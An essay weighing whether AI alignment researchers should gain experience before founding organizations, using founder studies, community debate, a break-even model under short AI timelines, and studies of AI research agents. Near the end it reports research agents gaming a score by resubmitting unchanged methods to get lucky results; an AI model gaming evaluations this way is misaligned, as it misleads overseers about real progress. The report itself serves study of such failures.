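In the census study, founders with industry experience were 2.4 times as likely as those without it to build a company in the top 0.1 percent by headcount. Building a company that large takes skill at raising money, hiring and managing, which people tend to acquire over a career. A group of six researchers needs less of that skill, so the ratio probably overstates how much experience would help the founder of a small research organization. The studies of scientists are a closer guide to the research itself. They found that an experienced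 researcher's next paper is no more likely to be her best than an earlier one.

Hiring still matters in a small group, because each person makes up a large share of it. The head of Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, wrote in reply to Kidd that research is often such an organization's main product and talented people one of its main inputs. He compared a chief executive who spends a lot of time thinking about research to Elon Musk talking to engineers about rockets. A founder who is good at attracting investors but can't tell whether an experiment worked would be badly suited to running such an organization.

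### Organizations that do harm

An investor can lose only the money they put in. A commenter called Cleo argued that this is why investors like founders who take risks, and that founders in AI safety should be more cautious because the harm they can do has no such limit. For example, an organization might cost $5 million and have a 10 percent chance of doing $100 million worth of good, a 10 percent chance of doing $100 million worth of harm, and an 80 percent chance of doing neither. An investor who collected the gains without paying for the harm would expect to make $5 million. Including the harm, the expected loss is $5 million.

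A research organization could do harm by publishing a test for deception that has a flaw nobody notices. Developers who relied on the test might release a dangerous model they would otherwise have held back.

The unilateralist's curse arises when several people consider a risky project and any one of them can start it alone. If ten people independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 10 percent chance of mistaking it for a good one, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will start it. If more experience halved each person's chance of error, the figure would fall to 40 percent. But if a campaign to encourage founders then doubled the number of people considering the project, it would rise to 64 percent.

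Kidd thinks few safety startups could do significant harm, because so many people are already working to make AI more capable. His exceptions were a new company building frontier AI models and an advocacy group that damaged the cause. Habryka told Chen that people trying to influence AI are probably mistaken if they don't see a substantial chance of making things worse.

One commenter spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organization, recruit people at workshops. The clearest effect on any participant was that one who had started out uninterested in AI safety left an unrelated job to help make OpenAI's systems more capable. The commenter still guessed that the workshops did more good than harm. Kidd estimates that about 2 percent of MATS alumni work on increasing AI capabilities at leading companies.

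A mediocre organization can also do harm by employing people who would have done better work elsewhere. This is probably a minor problem for junior staff, since MATS rejects more than nine in ten applicants and some of those it rejects would otherwise have no job in the field. It is more serious when a new organization hires one of the few experienced researchers or takes up much of a senior adviser's time. Another commenter made the opposite point, that a good founder creates jobs that would not otherwise exist, while someone who joins an existing organization adds only the difference between her work and the next-best candidate's.

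The possibility of harm strengthens the case for experience, especially the kind that helps people recognize a bad plan. It also makes the startup studies less relevant, because they count a harmful company as a success if it grows.

### What counts as experience in a young field

Hardly anyone has ten years in alignment, so "experienced" has to mean closer to three or five years, which a person can have by their late twenties. According to 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda led a research team at Google DeepMind at 26 with only an undergraduate degree. He told the interviewer he could have much more impact by making 10 to 20 other researchers better. Nanda also advised readers of Kidd's post to get some experience in the field before founding anything, and his own career suggests that people can do this before 35.

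Three kinds of earlier work could count as industry experience for an alignment founder. Employers tend to look first for machine learning. Kidd says that more and more MATS mentors mainly want people who can carry out research, usually in machine learning, and that many of them think people can learn research taste and strategy on the job. Habryka agrees that people often do, but adds that many mentors who do good research don't know what matters most for the field, so working for one may not teach it. Kidd also expects mentors to put more weight on strategy as AI systems take over more of the experimental work, which would make skill at running experiments less useful preparation for founding.

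Work on alignment itself is the closest equivalent to experience in the same narrow industry. Nanda argues that it matters because founders must constantly judge what is best, with no mentor to defer to and often no clear sign when they are wrong. He thinks this applies even to organizations that take up an established line of research. His own specialty is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their answers, and most attempts to found organizations for it seem to him doomed. Habryka wants founders to show that they understand alignment's main problems by writing about them in public, or at least to spend a substantial period with a mentor who understands them. A few years of alignment experience could go out of date as AI changes, and experience generally predicts performance less well in knowledge-intensive industries.

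People can learn to manage researchers by working in fields other than alignment. Habryka told Chen that almost every chief executive around him seems to be making it up as they go along, and that he knows perhaps five of them. Y Combinator attracted him because it gave access to people who had watched many organizations face difficult decisions, such as how to hire a lot of staff quickly without ruining the organization. A 45-year-old who has run a laboratory in another science could offer some of this experience to a 27-year-old founder who knows alignment well.

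#### Apollo Research

Nanda wrote that he struggled to think of organizations that had gone well without at least one "highly experienced and competent co-founder". He didn't object to people who knew little about AI safety founding an organization with a partner who knew more. Another commenter asked whether Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, had anyone highly experienced when it began. Someone replied that Chris Akin, its chief operating officer, was highly experienced and had joined shortly after the start. Someone then objected that Nanda meant experience in AI safety, which Akin's LinkedIn profile didn't seem to show.

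Apollo looks like a counterexample if only long experience in alignment counts, but its founders weren't complete beginners, since MATS lists Apollo among the organizations that MATS researchers founded. If Akin's experience was important to Apollo's success, Apollo is an example of young alignment researchers finding an experienced manager early rather than waiting to gain that experience themselves.

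Kidd's reply to Nanda used Nanda as an example. When Kidd first asked him to be a MATS mentor, Nanda had relatively few papers and, as far as Kidd knew, little mentoring experience. He became one of the field's most influential mentors, and Kidd would make the same choice again. This is good evidence that young researchers can handle more responsibility than their records suggest. But Nanda did this within a programme that others ran, so the example supports promoting people early at least as much as it supports founding organizations early.

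### Kidd's case for more founders

Kidd mainly argues that founders multiply the work of others. Each year, applications to MATS grew by a factor of 2.2 from mentors and 1.8 from fellows, but the number of people working as researchers grew by only 25 percent. Kidd wanted the field to be 10 to 100 times larger within eight years and considered founders and training programmes the main constraint.

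Growth of 25 percent a year would make the field about six times larger in eight years. Growing tenfold in that time would require 33 percent a year, and growing a hundredfold would require 78 percent. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reports headcounts that imply growth of 40 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, which would make the field nearly 15 times larger if it continued for eight years. Kidd's tenfold target would therefore require faster growth only if the 25 percent figure is right, while the hundredfold target would require much faster growth in either case.

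Kidd also argued that talented people choose research because it offers more status, higher pay and better access to offices and advisers. People who worry about AI tend to be sceptical and averse to risk, which makes them less likely to start organizations. Funders had sometimes deliberately held back the growth of new organizations, and incubators had arrived late. Kidd, who acknowledged a conflict of interest as a founder, wanted career advisers to present founding as a serious option, funders to invite proposals for new organizations, and incubators such as Halcyon Futures and Catalyze Impact to become more prominent.

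Nanda replied that founding an organization already brings fairly high status, at least once it has some momentum, and that loudly promoting it to junior people was a bad way to get more good founders. Kidd said that junior people were not his main audience, and that he had done little to encourage the tenth of MATS alumni who became founders beyond a short talk in each programme and an offer to chat. This suggests that many of the people most suited to founding already do it without much persuasion, and that a campaign would mostly reach people who are less keen.

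#### Growing the field without lowering its standards

Habryka favoured more organizations but thought Kidd's reasons were weak. He wrote that if the aim was only to put more people to work, large organizations such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind could absorb plenty of them, though he thought the consequences would often be bad. He also doubted that a bigger field could simply filter out weaker people, because those who failed to get grants or jobs would learn to imitate whatever the selectors were looking for. Kidd had not felt much pressure from such imitation at MATS. Another commenter noted that investment banks and trading firms select from crowds of ambitious applicants, but conceded that selection is harder in AI safety because it takes so long to see who was good.

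A commenter named Jeremy thought people easily overestimate multiplier effects, because the people they recruit often switch from the important problem to an easier one that doesn't help. He thought this was especially a problem with founders of new organizations, and that MATS had mostly made this switch. He also called MATS the most impressively well-run organization he had encountered. If he is right about both, running an organization well does not ensure that it works on the right things, which is another reason to doubt that general business experience is enough.

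Habryka's most specific prediction was that young founders would, by default, build vaguely safety-related training tasks for AI models and sell them to AI companies, which he guessed would make things worse. Kidd knew of only two such startups that had come out of the AI safety community, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promoted safety. Habryka answered that selling training tasks had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within a year or two. Kidd's count mostly reflects decisions people made before that money was available, so it is weak evidence about what the next founders will choose.

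One commenter thought the training tasks could also help by making models lie less often, making deliberate deception easier to distinguish from ordinary errors. Another replied sceptically that developers could describe a task that teaches a model to navigate Wikipedia as reducing false statements, even though it would mainly make the model more capable.

#### Incubators

Habryka has advised about two dozen people not to start an incubator, usually because they had never done the kind of work they wanted to help others do. He thinks Y Combinator succeeded because experienced founders ran it. He made a tentative exception for Chen, who had already built two funding and forecasting platforms. Chen was starting an incubator called Surplus for 10 to 20 founders, with about $100,000 for each, and hadn't decided whether to look mainly for first-time founders. If Habryka is right, expanding incubators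 would take time from some of the experienced people that new research organizations also need.

Another objection was that incubators help people start more of what already exists. One commenter argued that the best reason to found an organization is to work on a problem everyone else has missed, and that founders won't find one by asking for feedback on pitches. They would be more likely to start a fifth company for evaluating AI models. Kidd replied that there were only three or four evaluation organizations of a decent size, with plenty of room to specialize in areas such as biological or cyber risks. He had also found that feedback on pitches can reveal gaps. A founder who joins an established line of work needs less originality, but she will compete for staff and grants with more experienced groups.

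By the end of the discussion, Kidd and Nanda disagreed less about research organizations than the post's title suggests. Kidd wrote that strong researchers should found research organizations, and that learning on the job works better for people starting training programmes, advocacy groups or products. Nanda thought training programmes were only "a bit less dicey", and another commenter doubted that people who don't understand the field should try to build it. Both men's advice to a 25-year-old researcher who wants to found a research organization depends on how good a researcher she already is.

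### What data on founders would show

Kidd and his critics argued mainly from examples they remembered. Nobody in the discussion cited a systematic dataset of alignment founders. Kidd's figure that a tenth of MATS alumni became founders doesn't show how experienced they were or how well their organizations did.

Even if Nanda's impression of the successful organizations is right, a list of them can't show whether having an experienced cofounder makes success more likely, because it leaves out the organizations that didn't succeed. Suppose that 100 organizations have started, 20 have done well, and 18 of those 20 had an experienced cofounder. If 50 of the 100 had one, organizations with an experienced cofounder succeeded 36 percent of the time and the others 4 percent. If 90 had one, both groups succeeded 20 percent of the time. If 95 had one, organizations with an experienced cofounder succeeded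 about 19 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent, or two out of five, for the others.

People forget small organizations that closed after a year, which makes the problem worse. They may also remember a successful founder as more experienced than she was at the time. Someone who knew only Nanda's current reputation would probably not guess how few papers he had when Kidd first approached him.

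A useful dataset would include every organization that started in a given period and record its founders' earlier work, with separate counts of years in machine learning, alignment and management. Several years later, reviewers who didn't know the founders' backgrounds could judge how much the research had helped. Even then, the field may be too small for a precise answer. If Kidd's 150 organizations divided evenly by experience and 20 percent of the less experienced group succeeded, the other group would need a success rate of about 41 percent for researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A reasonable guess from the startup studies is a relative gain of 10 or 20 percent, which would be far too small to detect.

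Incubators are well placed to collect such data, because application forms record applicants' experience before anyone knows how they will do. Kidd says Catalyze Impact has received a large number of applications from researchers. Tracking both accepted applicants and those who narrowly missed a place would also help show what the incubator contributed.

The nearest comparison among nonprofits is probably Ambitious Impact, formerly Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities based on ideas its staff have already researched. Its records could show whether founders without experience in a charity's field do as well as those who have it. But they would be weaker evidence of whether inexperienced people can choose what to work on, as an alignment founder must, because the staff have done much of the choosing. An alignment founder may also wait years to learn whether her research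 question was a good one, whereas a charity that distributes vitamin supplements can count how many children it reaches.

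## Waiting for experience when the useful period may be short

A researcher who takes a job for three years before founding an organization gives up three years of that organization's work. That loss is small if human alignment research stays useful for forty years, but it is most of the useful period if AI systems overtake human researchers within four years.

### A simple model

As an illustration, suppose that an organization's work matters for H more years and that each of those years is worth the same. Waiting T years multiplies the founder's chance of success by r. If she founds today, she gets H useful years at her present odds. If she waits, she gets H − T years at odds r times as good. Waiting pays if

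r(H − T) > H

which means that H must exceed Tr ÷ (r − 1), the break-even horizon.

In the census data, 0.26 percent of founders with at least three years of experience in their startup's exact industry reached the top 0.1 percent for growth, compared with 0.11 percent of founders new to the sector. If three years of work caused all of that difference, r would be about 2.36, and a three-year wait would be worthwhile when H exceeds about 5.2 years.

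The answer is very different if only age matters. Founders of 50 reached top growth 1.8 times as often as founders of 30, which would be about 3 percent a year if the rise were steady. Over three years r would be about 1.09, and H would have to exceed about 35 years for waiting to be worthwhile. Even this overstates the benefit of waiting at 26, because the age curve is flat between 25 and 35. In that range r would be 1, and waiting would not be worthwhile for any H.

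The same inequality gives the improvement that a founder needs for any horizon.

| Useful years left (H) | r needed for a one-year wait | r needed for a three-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | Waiting never pays |
| 4 | 1.33 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| 13 | 1.08 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| 40 | 1.03 | 1.08 |

### Corrections to the model

The ratio of 2.36 is almost certainly too high for a three-year wait, because the "at least three years" group includes people who spent decades in their industry. If the typical founder in that group had ten years' experience, a newcomer would have to wait ten years for the same odds, and the break-even horizon would be about 17 years.

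Part of the gap probably also reflects who gets experience rather than what they learn from it. The guess that best fits the studies of causation is that experience itself raises the chance of success by only 10 to 20 percent. At 10 percent, a three-year wait breaks even if the useful period lasts 33 years. At 20 percent, it breaks even if the period lasts 18 years.

So far the model has assigned no value to the years in a job, but an employed researcher also produces research. Let w be the value of one year of her work as an employee, as a fraction of the expected value of one year of the organization she could found today. The break-even horizon is then T(r − w) ÷ (r − 1). If r is 1.2, the horizon falls from 18 years to 10.5 when w is 0.5, and to 4.5 when w is 0.9. If w is above 1, she should take the job even if she learns nothing from it.

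A value of w above 1 is quite possible. Most new organizations fail, so starting one may have a lower expected value than good work in an established team. But w should count only what she adds beyond what the person who would otherwise get the job would add, which could be little in a programme that rejects nine in ten applicants.

She may also never leave the job, and even a 20 percent chance of that would more than cancel a 20 percent gain in her odds.

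When an organization could easily do harm, however, a modest improvement in judgment can justify a long wait. Suppose that a new organization has a 10 percent chance of doing good and a 5 percent chance of doing equal harm, for a net benefit of 5 percentage points. Three years of experience change those chances to 12 and 4 percent, which raises the net benefit to 8 points. The chance of doing good rises by only a fifth, but the expected value rises by three fifths, so r is 1.6 and the break-even horizon is 8 years instead of 18.

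New organizations also need time to hire people and get started. If that takes a year in which the organization produces nothing, every break-even horizon in the simple model is a year longer. With only one useful year left, a new organization would achieve nothing, while a researcher who joined an existing team could start contributing within weeks. A very short horizon is therefore a reason not to found anything now, as well as a reason not to wait and found something later.

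The assumption that every year is worth the same may be the hardest to correct. If early findings shape how companies train all their later systems, a founder who waits misses the most valuable years. But if the most important work can be done only on the systems that exist just before AI overtakes human researchers, she might miss little, as long as her organization is running by then.

### Putting forecasts into the model

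Forecasts of AI progress differ enough to change whether waiting for experience makes sense. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

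The main evidence Lifland and colleagues cite is an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it historically did. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and from this Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone is multiplying the pace by 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their earlier model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November. But METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate, and the estimate covers only that company.

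Several of the group's simpler methods extend recent trends in a straight line or at a constant growth rate. They give arrival dates for the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and most leave out any further speed-up from automation.

The two guests on the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) disagree about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts it at around 20 percent, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

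Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether better software can keep speeding up AI research when the supply of computing power is fixed. Better AI would use the same chips more efficiently to find further improvements, which would make the AI better still. Kokotajlo thinks this loop will probably run far enough to speed up progress dramatically. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to expect it to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement.

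Others fall between these views or expect even faster change. The podcast's host expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows progress (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

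If alignment research by people stops being useful when AI researchers surpass them, the AI Futures Project's forecast implies a useful period, H, of about one year from December 2026. If superintelligence arrives by 2030, H is three or four years. In either case, a three-year wait uses up all or nearly all of the useful period. Erdil's median implies an H of about 13 years, and in the simple model the wait is then worthwhile only if r exceeds 1.3. Even then, a gain of 10 or 20 percent is too small, unless the years in a job are valuable in themselves.

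A researcher can weigh several forecasts instead of choosing one. Suppose she thinks that one useful year and 13 are equally likely. Founding now gives her an average of seven useful years. Waiting three years gives her none in the first case and ten in the second, an average of five, so r must exceed 1.4. Putting the seven-year average into the formula would give a threshold of 1.75, which is too high because she loses only one useful year by waiting if the period is short. If her work as an employee is also worth half as much as founding, the r she needs falls to 1.2, which is at the top of the range the startup evidence suggests, so the choice is close to even.

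But a year of work may be worth more if dangerous systems are arriving soon. If she values the single year in the short case five times as highly, and ignores the value of her job, r must exceed 1.8 instead of 1.4.

#### Why forecasts are an unreliable measure of H

Forecasts can change much faster than a founder can carry out a three-year plan. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of rapid AI progress, and they later revised the figure to about 75 percent. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had shortened only slightly. Less than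 three months later, they concluded that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

A researcher who takes a job can reconsider every few months instead of committing to three years. A founder can't reverse her decision as easily, because staff and funders depend on her.

Human research might also remain useful after AI surpasses people at research overall. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If so, independent groups that can test what such a system does might matter most just after it arrives, though perhaps not for long. They also call for a pause in frontier development followed by an international agreement, which would lengthen H for everyone.

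### Whether AI agents reduce the value of experience

AI agents could also make waiting less worthwhile by supplying what a beginner lacks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each of ten problems, such as deception and flattery, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, and received a score for how much the model's behaviour had improved.

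For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten problems, from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and for 2.5 years on average. All had written a paper on at least one of the problems, and they had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without significantly damaging the model's general abilities.

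The contest favored the agents, because they could learn from earlier attempts while the people had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150, which makes it look somewhat better than it was. Chen and colleagues accept both points and add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

In another part of the experiment, the researchers gave 30 new agent runs a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so the human ideas made no measurable difference on these problems. The people who supplied the ideas had 2.5 years of experience, nearly as much as a founder would gain by waiting three years. But the study didn't compare them with beginners, so it can't show whether that experience had improved their ideas.

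All of these problems came with a score from tests that somebody had to choose or build. An alignment founder more often has to decide which problem is worth working on before a good test exists. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured something closer to this skill by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice in 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human experts.

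Fable 5 scored only narrowly above chance, and guessing could have produced the scores of all the other models that Baig and colleagues tested. Fable 5's score rose with more computation, from 48 percent at low effort to 60 percent at the highest setting. Some of its remaining mistakes came from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question shown with it.

It is less clear that the experts' judgment was good. The ten raters had between six months and four years of experience. On proposals written for the same question, their first judgments agreed only 53 percent of the time. Agreement reached 68 percent after the raters discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments that raters felt strongly confident about. The 77 percent figure applies to pairs of proposals that the researchers had also selected for a large difference in score. A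 few years' experience apparently didn't lead people to the same answer on an ordinary pair.

More time might have helped. A reader of *TASTE* on the discussion site LessWrong calculated that raters had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and noted that the models used little computation and could not search the web. The benchmark also measures agreement between people, not whether the preferred project would have worked. A founder who spends three years in the field may learn to share its preferences without learning to choose better projects.

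Models do much better once somebody has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate agent ran. The best model matched the experts' score with less than half the computing power, although the uncertainty ranged from a small advantage to a fourfold one. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

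AI agents therefore seem to reduce the value of experience in running experiments more than the value of experience in choosing them. If agents supplied half the advantage a founder would gain from three years of work, an r of 1.2 would fall to 1.1, and the break-even horizon would rise from 18 years to 33.

Agents could also raise the value of research judgment, because a founder who directs agents that do the work of twenty people can waste that much work by choosing a bad question. If the problem has a reliable score, she may find out within a day and try something else. Otherwise, quick experiments may only give her more results that she can't interpret.

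She would also have to check the agents' work. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. Agents also can't yet replace good staff in general. Hong tested six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

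### Why founders and funders may disagree

A founder and a funder can reasonably make different choices even if they agree on every number in the model. Suppose that each new organization has a 10 percent chance of success. A funder who makes 50 independent grants can expect five successes, and the chance of having none is only about one in 200. But each founder has a 90 percent chance of failing, which may leave her with no savings, a gap in her publications and a harder job search.

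If a success is worth $10 million to the funder and each grant costs $500,000, the expected return is twice the cost, so the funder should want all 50 people to start at once. A founder might prefer a job that gives her a 60 percent chance of making a smaller contribution, even if its expected value is somewhat lower. She can reasonably care about her own income and prospects, which the funder's calculation leaves out.

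A founder who cared only about making AI safer would have less reason to disagree with the funder, because her career is one of many that could help the field, and it matters little which of them succeed. But few people can ignore their need for an income, and she may know things about her abilities and alternatives that the funder can't learn from an application.

Short horizons widen the difference between a founder and a funder. With 12 useful years left, a founder could make four attempts of three years each. At 10 percent each time, she would have a 34 percent chance of at least one success, even if she learned nothing from her failures. With three useful years left, she has only one attempt, while the funder can still spread its money over 50 people. She also has to plan for the short forecasts possibly being wrong. A funder that expected superhuman AI in 2027 might reasonably spend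 everything before then, but a 26-year-old who did the same with her savings and reputation might still need both at 30.

Funding 50 organizations makes it less likely that all of a funder's grants will fail, but the organizations may still fail together if they all rely on the same method or forecast. The risk of harm also grows with the number of grants. If each organization has a 2 percent chance of doing serious damage, any one founder will probably do none, but the chance that at least one of the 50 will is about 64 percent. A funder therefore has more reason to expect harm from its grants than a founder has to expect it from a single organization.
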